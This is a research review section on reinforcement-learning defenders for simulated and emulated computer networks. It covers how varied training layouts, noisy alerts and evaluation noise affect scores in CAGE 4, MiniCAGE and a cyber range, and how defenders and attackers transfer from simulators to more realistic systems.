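More training doesn't remove the loss when two scenarios require different responses to the same observation. A single policy has to compromise, whatever the size of its network. If the compromise lowers its score by 15 points, the shortfall approaches 15 points, not zero, as training continues. A network that is too small for the variety of scenarios can also cause a lasting loss, but a larger one may fix that. On Procgen, the smallest network that Cobbe and colleagues tried almost completely failed to train, while larger ones learned faster and generalised better.

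McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of deep reinforcement learning for security, ran two small experiments that illustrate these costs. Both used MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE 2. In one, they trained defenders against BLine, Meander or a mix of both:

| Training attacker | Score against BLine | Score against Meander | Score against the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLine | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
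| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained on both attackers avoided the BLine specialist's very bad result against Meander. But it scored 21 points worse than that specialist against BLine, and 18 points worse than the Meander specialist against Meander. Its average against the mix was 1.2 points better than the BLine specialist's, far less than the uncertainty in either score. If all three trained for the same number of steps, the mixed defender had about half as much practice against each attacker as that attacker's specialist, so longer training might close some of these gaps.

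In the other experiment, McFadden and colleagues changed which side moves first in each step. A defender that always trained with the attacker moving first scored −18.3 when the order was random. A defender trained with a random order scored worse on the same test, at −24.6, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. The first defender's score shows that a better policy for random order exists, but training with a random order failed to find it. A conflict between the two orders therefore can't explain the whole loss.

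The choice of the single training condition mattered even more. A defender trained only on moving first scored −45.5 when the order was random, 27 points worse than the one trained only on moving second. Similarly, a comparison between training on one network and training on many could favour either side, depending on which single network the researchers pick.

### One layout against fresh layouts in CAGE 4

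Rice and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the number of training networks in CAGE 4. KEEP's released trainer uses only one layout because it builds its 25 copies of the simulator from the same random seed and reuses them at every update. The released defender may have been trained differently. Nothing in the repository links it to a particular run, and the trainer builds a slightly smaller policy, with 459,783 parameters instead of the released policy's 476,167.

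They retrained KEEP from scratch, drawing fresh layouts at every update. For one training seed, they also trained a version on the single layout. Both versions learned from five episodes per update for 2,000 updates, or 10,000 episodes in total. The tests used the same 100 episodes, with varied layouts and the ordinary scripted attacker.

| Updates | Single layout | Fresh layouts | Lead of the single layout |
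|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −458.45 | −482.58 | 24.1 |
| 800 | −305.72 | −336.11 | 30.4 |
| 1,200 | −352.95 | −371.37 | 18.4 |
| 1,600 | −312.22 | −360.36 | 48.1 |
| 2,000, average of four evaluations | −387.12 | −316.72 | −70.4 |

This pattern would be expected if variety slows early learning and prevents overfitting later. But the fresh-layout defender took the lead only at the last checkpoint, and both defenders' scores rose and fell throughout training. The single-layout defender lost 64 points between 1,600 and 2,000 updates on a like-for-like evaluation, and the fresh-layout defender lost 35 between 800 and 1,200. If training had stopped at 1,600 updates, the single layout would have looked better.

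A single training seed gives little evidence about whether the final difference would recur. With three training seeds, the defenders trained on fresh layouts finished at −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, a spread of 126.7 points. Changing only the seed moved the score more than changing the layouts did. The layout comparison used the seed that gave the worst of these three results.

The three final scores have a standard deviation of about 66 points. If scores from training on a single layout vary as much, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of 66 × √2, or about 94 points. Researchers would then need about 14 runs of each kind of training for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 70 points, and about 170 of each for a difference of 20. These estimates are rough because three runs give only a crude measure of the spread. Using the same seeds for both kinds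 of training might reduce the number of runs needed.

Even a reliable result for KEEP might not apply to other defenders. KEEP's policy does not read a fixed list, and a policy that does could lose much more from training on a single layout.

Another of Rice and colleagues' experiments shows that an early lead can be misleading. They trained one version of KEEP that waited while an action was in progress, as it normally does, and one that kept issuing orders. The version that didn't wait was ahead with all four training seeds after 100 updates, by an average of 1,213 points, but behind with all four after 200.

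### Noise in the test scores

CAGE 4's official evaluation fixes the random seed for the networks but not for the defender's choices. KEEP draws its actions at random, so its score on the same network can differ from run to run. When Rice and colleagues repeated the evaluation, 88.9% of the variance in KEEP's episode scores came from these draws and their consequences, and the rest came from differences between scenarios.

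In points, the draws contribute a standard deviation of 59.39 and the scenarios one of 21.03. Together, they give an episode score a standard deviation of

√(59.39² + 21.03²) = 63.0.

The average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of 63.0/√100, or 6.3 points. For the difference between two equally noisy defenders, the standard error is 6.3 × √2, or 8.9 points, so a gain of less than about 18 points is hard to distinguish from chance. For a gain of five points to equal two standard errors, each defender would need about 1,270 episodes. Testing both defenders on the same networks removes only the scenario part of the noise, which reduces the standard error at 100 episodes to about 8.4 points. The top two entries in the CAGE 4 competition finished only 4.65 points apart after 100 episodes.

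The small contribution from scenarios may also mean that CAGE 4 is a poor test of the benefit of varied networks. Its random scenarios seem about equally difficult for KEEP, so they may not differ enough to reveal the weaknesses of a defender trained on only one. However, the estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 71.6% to 99.8% for the share due to KEEP's own draws, and a defender overfitted to one layout might show much larger differences between networks than KEEP does.

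The way a defender selects actions during testing can affect its score far more than this noise. The same KEEP defender scores −187.32 when it randomly samples its actions, but −552.22 in greedy mode, where it always takes the most probable action, possibly because a greedy defender can repeat an ineffective action for as long as its observation stays the same. This 365-point gap is about five times the final difference between the two kinds of layout training. Comparing scores from a study that samples actions with scores from one that uses greedy mode could therefore make variety look very helpful or very harmful when it has no effect.

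### The charge for restoring a host

CAGE 4's unlisted one-point penalty for every *restore* could also hide a benefit of variety. The code describes the penalty as being for the host's downtime. If the defender is still busy, the simulator ignores the order, so no host goes down, but it still deducts the point.

The standard observation doesn't show whether a defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert get this information from code their developers added. When Rice and colleagues switched this code off in H-MARL Expert, the simulator carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, but the score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. The entire drop came from penalties for restores that never happened.

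Even with this code enabled, the restore penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders' scores, because KEEP orders 77.46 restores per episode and H-MARL Expert orders 37.20.

Varied training may change how often a defender restores hosts, especially if it can't tell which response suits the current network. In an invented example, a defender trained on many networks orders 30 more restores per episode than one trained on a single network, at a penalty of one point each, but prevents 25 points of other losses. It scores five points lower even though the attacker does less damage. The lower score may be fair if restores interrupt people's work, but readers can judge that only if researchers report the number of restores separately from the remaining losses.

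### How often studies check for these problems

Many studies don't run enough training seeds to tell a real improvement from luck. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers published between 2018 and 2025, with two reviewers assessing each paper. They counted how many had three problems that matter here:

| Problem | Clearly present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 22 |
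| No evidence that training had reached a stable policy | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| No adequate treatment of conditions that change over time | 23 | 13 | 30 |

The last row includes studies with a fixed attacker, which the review gives as an example of ignoring changes in how others behave, the most common failing in this category. The row doesn't count only fixed attackers, and its "absent" column includes papers whose task doesn't change over time. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defence. The review also excludes systems with several learning agents, which rules out most work on CAGE 4 and on attackers that learn.

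For CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues examined five sets of published comparisons, including the competition leaderboard. None included all the information needed to compare its scores with others, such as the exact defender and how it selected actions. Three of the five rank defenders, all using only the ordinary scripted attacker. A defender that became more robust by training against varied attackers would not rank higher for it, and might rank lower if it had lost some performance against that script.

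### A fair test of variety

Research on video games already has experiments that control the training budget. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen competition that allowed every entry 8 million training steps and 200 levels per game. Cobbe and colleagues also kept the budget equal when they varied the number of levels, and they used four training seeds. A similar test for network defence could work as follows:

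1. Draw 1,000 training networks from one generator and arrange them in nested sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, so that each set contains all the smaller ones.
2. Train one defender on each set for 50,000 episodes, with the same policy design, settings and training attacker.
3. Repeat this with 20 training seeds, drawing new nested sets each time so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.
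4. Freeze the defenders and test them on 100 unseen networks from the generator and 100 from outside its range, such as larger networks or ones with more false alerts.
5. Repeat the tests against attackers missing from training, including a harsher script such as Wrecker and new attackers from a separate search against each defender.

Because the sets are nested, all four defenders train on the first network, so comparing their scores there directly measures how much variety lowers performance. The defender with one network spends 50,000 episodes there, while the others spend about 5,000, 500 and 50. If the last defender scores 40 points worse than the first on that network, the gap is the effect of dividing the same number of episodes among 1,000 networks. The researchers could then train all four defenders for four times as long. If the gap shrinks to five points, most of it was temporary.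 If it stays near 40, the networks probably conflict or the policy is too small.

The researchers should save each defender at regular intervals, since KEEP's scores moved by tens of points between checkpoints. They need separate validation networks to choose which version to test, because choosing the one that scores best on the test networks would partly select for luck.

Testing four set sizes with 20 seeds each requires 80 training runs, or 160 if the researchers also compare a fixed-list policy with a graph policy. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs for each setting and encourage 20 or more for stronger claims. They trained 80 defenders to compare four groups of settings in MiniCAGE, so 80 runs are feasible in a small simulator. Rice and colleagues say retraining KEEP takes days of processor time per seed, so CAGE 4 is better suited to confirming a result than to initial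 experiments.

The researchers should report the average score on the unseen networks, the average over the worst 5% of them, and the spread across training seeds. The worst-5% average requires several episodes on each network. Suppose that 100 networks were all equally hard and that scores followed a bell curve with the standard deviation of 59 from KEEP's draws. With one episode per network, the worst score would still be about 150 points below the average, purely by chance. With 20 episodes per network, the worst network's average would be only about 33 points below, so a network where the defender really fails would be much easier to find.

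## Do the gains carry over to real networks?

The tests described so far took place in simulators, and a defender that passes them could still fail on a real network. Advocates of scenario randomisation hope to prevent this by training on scenarios so varied that the real network is just one more case, as Tobin and colleagues argued for simulated images. Sceptics reply that a simulator can vary only what its developers put into it. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) note in *FOE-Dreamer* that simulators tend to leave out login delays, defensive actions that only partly work, services that depend on one another, and the traffic patterns of real users.

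Training draws a simulator's settings, such as the number of hosts and the rate of false alarms, from a range. Randomisation covers the real network if some combination of settings in that range makes the simulator behave much like it. If the best match lies just outside the range, widening the range solves the problem. But if every *restore* command succeeds in the simulator while some fail on the real network, no combination gives a good match, and widening the range won't help until someone adds a setting for failed commands.

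### The parts of the sim-to-real gap

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap in two, drawing on a November 2025 workshop with 25 experts from universities, companies and governments. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated hosts, users and attackers and real ones. The modelling gap comes from the way a designer turns a network into a learning problem: what the defender observes, what it can do, how time is divided into steps, and what earns a reward. An exact copy of a company's network would nearly close the virtualisation gap, but a defender that received only one alert bit per host from that copy would still have a large modelling gap.

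Randomisation can help with some of each part:

| Part of the gap | What randomisation can cover | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | How many there are, how they connect and what they run | A dependency between services that the simulator lacks |
| Users | How often they log in or set off false alarms | Behaviour that nobody has modelled |
| Attackers | Their targets, speed and order of attack | A technique missing from the simulator |
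| Observations | The rates of missed attacks and false alarms | A real source for information that only the simulator has |
| Actions | The chance that a command fails | A real command for an action that exists only in the simulator |
| Timing | Delays, and how long each action takes | Simultaneous events, if the simulator makes the two sides take turns |
| Rewards | The relative cost of an outage and a break-in | A cost that nobody has written down |

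Randomising rewards works only if the defender can observe the current penalties, such as the penalty for shutting down a server. Otherwise it has to learn a single compromise policy for all the penalties used in training.

Timing makes transfer to real networks harder because most simulators treat every step as the same length. On a real network, a scan might take seconds and a rebuild many minutes, and the attacker doesn't wait for either to finish. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulators with variable delays and overlapping actions. Training in such simulators can randomise the delays and overlaps.

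### An uncertain detector and an impossible observation

An invented example shows what a range of alert rates can and cannot do. Suppose that 5% of hosts are compromised and that, at each step, the detector flags half of the compromised hosts. If it also flags 1% of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged host is really compromised is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 72%.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that a host with one alert is compromised is only 34%. A defender trained only at the 1% rate may learn to restore a host after a single alert. On a network with the 5% rate, about two-thirds of those restores would be unnecessary. If training draws the rate from a range such as 1% to 10%, the defender can learn to wait for a second alert. At the 5% rate, a second alert raises the chance that the host is compromised from 34% to 84%.

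This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but many are not. In a scenario that Du and Kiekintveld describe, an administrator's routine health check looks exactly like an intruder's port scan. If that check runs repeatedly, a second alert adds little evidence of an intrusion. To prepare a defender for this, the simulator has to include the administrator's checks as well as a rate of false alarms.

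Suppose the simulator also gives the defender one bit per host that records whether the host is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call such information "magic", because no monitoring tool could reliably produce it. The bit is always right, so the defender learns to follow it and ignore the alerts, whatever the alert rates in training. On a real network, engineers have nothing to connect to that input. If they connect the detector's alerts, the defender will treat every alert as certain, and at the 5% rate it will be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The solution is to remove the bit and build the observation from what real tools record, as Hicks and colleagues say CyberWheel does.

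### Training with and without alert noise

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) report the most informative transfer test of defenders. They trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them, with no further training, in a cyber range, a network of 37 virtual machines with real operating systems and software. For two hours at a time, an automated attack tool called Lore tried to break into the machines while simulated users exchanged emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender received any new alerts from a monitoring system and could shut down a machine, cut it off from other subnets, or wait.

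The defenders lost points for machines that Lore controlled and for machines that they disabled themselves, with larger penalties for more important machines. Lore used one of two strategies. Under "Guided", it kept to the machines on the fastest route to the payroll server, while under "Exploratory", it chose its targets more randomly and had more actions available.

Two of the defenders had the same kind of graph policy and the same varied training in the MAL Simulator. In their paper on the simulator, Nyberg and colleagues explain that they varied the network's shape and size, the attacker's strategy and its entry point because a real defender wouldn't know these in advance. One of the two defenders also trained with noise, so at each step, each type of alert had a 1% chance of appearing falsely and a 1% chance of going missing. For comparison, the researchers tested a fixed rule that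 responded to every alert and a program that did nothing, and asked five people with experience of log analysis to do the same job.

| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, with users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,904 | −2,883 | −11,020 | −10,875 |
| Fixed rule | −4,721 | −9,525 | −11,586 | −12,157 |
| Trained without noise | −6,307 | −13,205 | −12,422 | −14,270 |
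| Trained with noise | −3,214 | −5,812 | −7,779 | −8,597 |
| People | – | −2,956 | – | −2,875 |

In all four conditions, the defender trained without noise did worse than the program that did nothing, even though it had trained on many networks and against many attackers. It was good at stopping Lore but disabled far too many machines. Against Exploratory with users present, it lost 1,815 points to the attack and 12,456 to its own actions. The defender trained with noise lost 3,032 points to the attack but only 5,565 to its own actions. Its total penalty was 37% to 56% smaller than the other defender's across the four conditions.

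This supports randomisation, but the choice of what to randomise matters. Varying the network and the attacker evidently did not teach the defender to cope with false alarms, while adding a small amount of alert noise helped a great deal, even though its fixed rate of 1% was below the real one. When the researchers ran the cyber range without an attacker and counted every alert as false, they found a rate of 1.7% per type of alert without users and 3.3% with them. They did not try training with a range of rates that included 3.3%, which might have worked better.

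The defender that trained with noise is still not clearly useful. It did worse than the program that did nothing against Guided and better against Exploratory, but each condition had only about eight episodes, and both differences are smaller than two standard errors. The people lost far fewer points to their own actions, about 800 to 1,100, but only three of them faced Guided and two faced Exploratory. Nyberg and colleagues also describe only one trained policy of each kind, so the training seed could explain some of the difference between the two.

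The cyber range results provide less evidence about varied networks. In some episodes, the researchers removed machines chosen from a list of three, which had no significant effect on any defender, including the fixed rule. This was a mild test because the machines weren't on Guided's route. The comparison also doesn't show how many points the defenders lost when they moved from the simulator, because it ranks them only by their cyber range scores.

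### What went wrong in the cyber range

Nyberg and colleagues also published a list of mishaps that show what a simulator can miss. A bug in the software that translated alerts for the defender blocked every alert about attempts to connect to other subnets. Training had included missed alerts, but at a rate of 1%. If each miss is independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, so the defender would never have practised with one type of alert missing for a whole episode. A designer could cover this case by switching off a randomly chosen type of alert in some training episodes.

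Other problems involved the defender's actions. Some commands failed because the monitoring system's queue was full, but the software treated them as successful. In an early version, cutting a machine off from other subnets also stopped its alerts from reaching the defender. At first, simulated users could also turn machines back on after the defender shut them down. The researchers disabled this, which made the experiment easier to run but less like a real office.

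The attacker also behaved differently from the one in training. A defender could shut the attacker out completely in the simulator, but in the cyber range, the machine where Lore started mistakenly had no monitoring software, so the defender could neither see activity on that machine nor disable it.

Developers could turn most of these problems into settings and randomise them, but only after finding them. A transfer test is therefore useful even when the defender does badly, because it shows what to vary next. Simple baselines are useful too. When a fault left Lore barely attacking, the researchers at first credited the defenders, and found the fault only when they ran the program that does nothing.

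### Moving attackers between simulators

Researchers have published more detail about moving attackers from simulation to more realistic systems than about moving defenders. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) provides a simulator and an emulator with the same interface, so an attacker can train quickly in the simulator and then run in the emulator without changes to its inputs and outputs. The emulator uses virtual machines and Metasploit, a standard tool for exploiting weaknesses. In experiments, an attacker trained in the simulator could run in the emulator, a useful check that the simulator's actions correspond to something real.

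The two sides of a transfer rarely share an interface. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in CyberWheel and moved them to other simulators without retraining. A hand-written translator described each host by how far the attack on it had progressed, and turned the policy's choice of host into a command for the new simulator. In one version, a neural network called an encoder also made observations from the two simulators look more alike. For the move to NetSecGame, another simulator, they used three training seeds with 500 test episodes each:

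| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% |
| No translator | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Even with the encoder, the attacker lost more than half of its wins when it moved from CyberWheel to NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues point out that the encoder reduced this drop by 70%, from 51.7 percentage points to 15.3. But the smaller drop is no advantage, because the encoder made the attacker much worse in CyberWheel and no better in NetSecGame. The encoder was essential for the move to CyberBattleSim, whose observations differ more from CyberWheel's. The attacker won all 20 test episodes there with the encoder and none without it.

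Saika and colleagues have much thinner evidence on emulation. They compared how often the attackers and a reference attacker in an emulator used each type of action. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the proportions are identical. It was 0.111 for the original CyberWheel attacker and 0.087 after translation. But an attacker could use the right proportions and still fail, for instance by launching every exploit before the scan it depends on. The researchers leave full tests in the emulator for later work.

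The main lesson for defenders is that they also need a translator between the simulator and the real network's alerts and commands, and a poor one can undo the gains from varied training. The win rates don't carry over to defenders, because a defender has a different job. It has to work out from unreliable alerts whether an attack is happening, while keeping services running for users.

### The UK programme's transfers

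The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme has moved defenders to more realistic systems, but most public accounts come from the contractors that did the work. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (April 2025) describes one such project. Three other companies trained defenders in PrimAITE, the programme's simulator. QinetiQ tested them there, then tested the best one in PalisAIDE, which Hicks and colleagues describe as the programme's most realistic environment, with virtual machines and physical hardware. Both environments represented a military communication network with several kinds of users and two kinds of attacker.

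QinetiQ judged the defenders by whether users could still carry out their missions, which is closer to what a network's owner cares about than a simulator's reward. It compared the network in normal operation, under attack, and under attack with a defender. It also checked whether the defender caused harm when there was no attack. Nyberg and colleagues' results suggest many defenders would fail that test.

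QinetiQ reports that the move revealed differences in how the two environments were set up, and that more varied training could make future defenders more robust. This is the only support for varied training that comes from moving a defender to physical hardware, but QinetiQ gives no scores from before or after the move. QinetiQ calls itself the independent evaluator. It did not train the defenders, but its part of the programme also provides their training environments, according to its *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. According to Hicks and colleagues, a 2025 paper by James Short, also of QinetiQ, was more cautious, reporting some success with the transfer but only after considerable engineering work.

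CAESAR, the simulator whose defenders improved on unseen networks as the number of training networks grew, also has an emulator. Miles, who works for the contractor Frazer-Nash, explains that CAESAR's defenders act through Elastic's security software, which companies use to monitor and control their machines. This narrows the modelling gap for actions. In 2024 he reported that training in the simulator was over 1,000 times faster than on a real system, and that the project had just made its "first successful transfer" into emulation. He does not define success or give scores. The improvement from more training networks was measured in simulation, and nobody has shown that it carries over to emulation.

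Contractors in the programme also report a trial on a physical network of servers, laptops, sensors and a robot. A trained defender blocked connections during a staged attack, and the contractors judged its responses suitable at all three stages they describe. The trial shows that such a defender can operate real equipment, but it included no comparison program, so it does not show how much the training contributed.

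### Training on the network itself

Du and Kiekintveld avoid having to transfer the defender by training it in the environment where it will be tested. They say the first report on CybORG found that defenders trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time in the matching emulator. We would also need their success rate in the simulator to tell how much their performance dropped.

Their own defender trained on eight virtual machines with real software, simulated users and two scripted attackers. One attacker withdraws from a host at the first sign of a decoy, while the other may carry on if the host looks valuable. The defender learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the computer network will respond, and practices mostly on those predictions. After three days of training, its losses were about half those of defenders trained with two other algorithms, Rainbow and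 IQN.

Training on varied networks and attackers is very slow with this approach. An episode lasts 100 steps of five seconds, or just over eight minutes, so three days allow about 520 episodes if they run one after another. Dividing them among 100 networks would leave about five for each. The 25,000 episodes that Bates and colleagues used for each defender would take about 145 days. Practice inside the world model makes up for some of the missing episodes, but that model can only learn from the users, attackers and network in its training data.

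Nyberg and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training the defender first in a simulator and then on data from the real network. Varied training would teach it general behavior, and the real data would correct errors caused by the simulator's inaccuracies. They have not tested this, and it assumes that the network's owner can collect enough data without letting a partly trained defender act on machines in use.

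### How far deployment has gone

None of these trials put a defender in charge of an organisation's working network. Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its response policy by reinforcement learning, and they add that surveys also place the field at the research stage. The "operational network" in Du and Kiekintveld's tests was emulated, with no real users or real attackers.

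QinetiQ says military users would still need, among other things, standards for deciding when a defender is safe to accept, ways for it to work with human operators, and tools for connecting it to existing systems. Nyberg and colleagues consider their own approach "still far from being practical" for a real organisation, mainly because false alarms easily lead their defenders to disable healthy machines.
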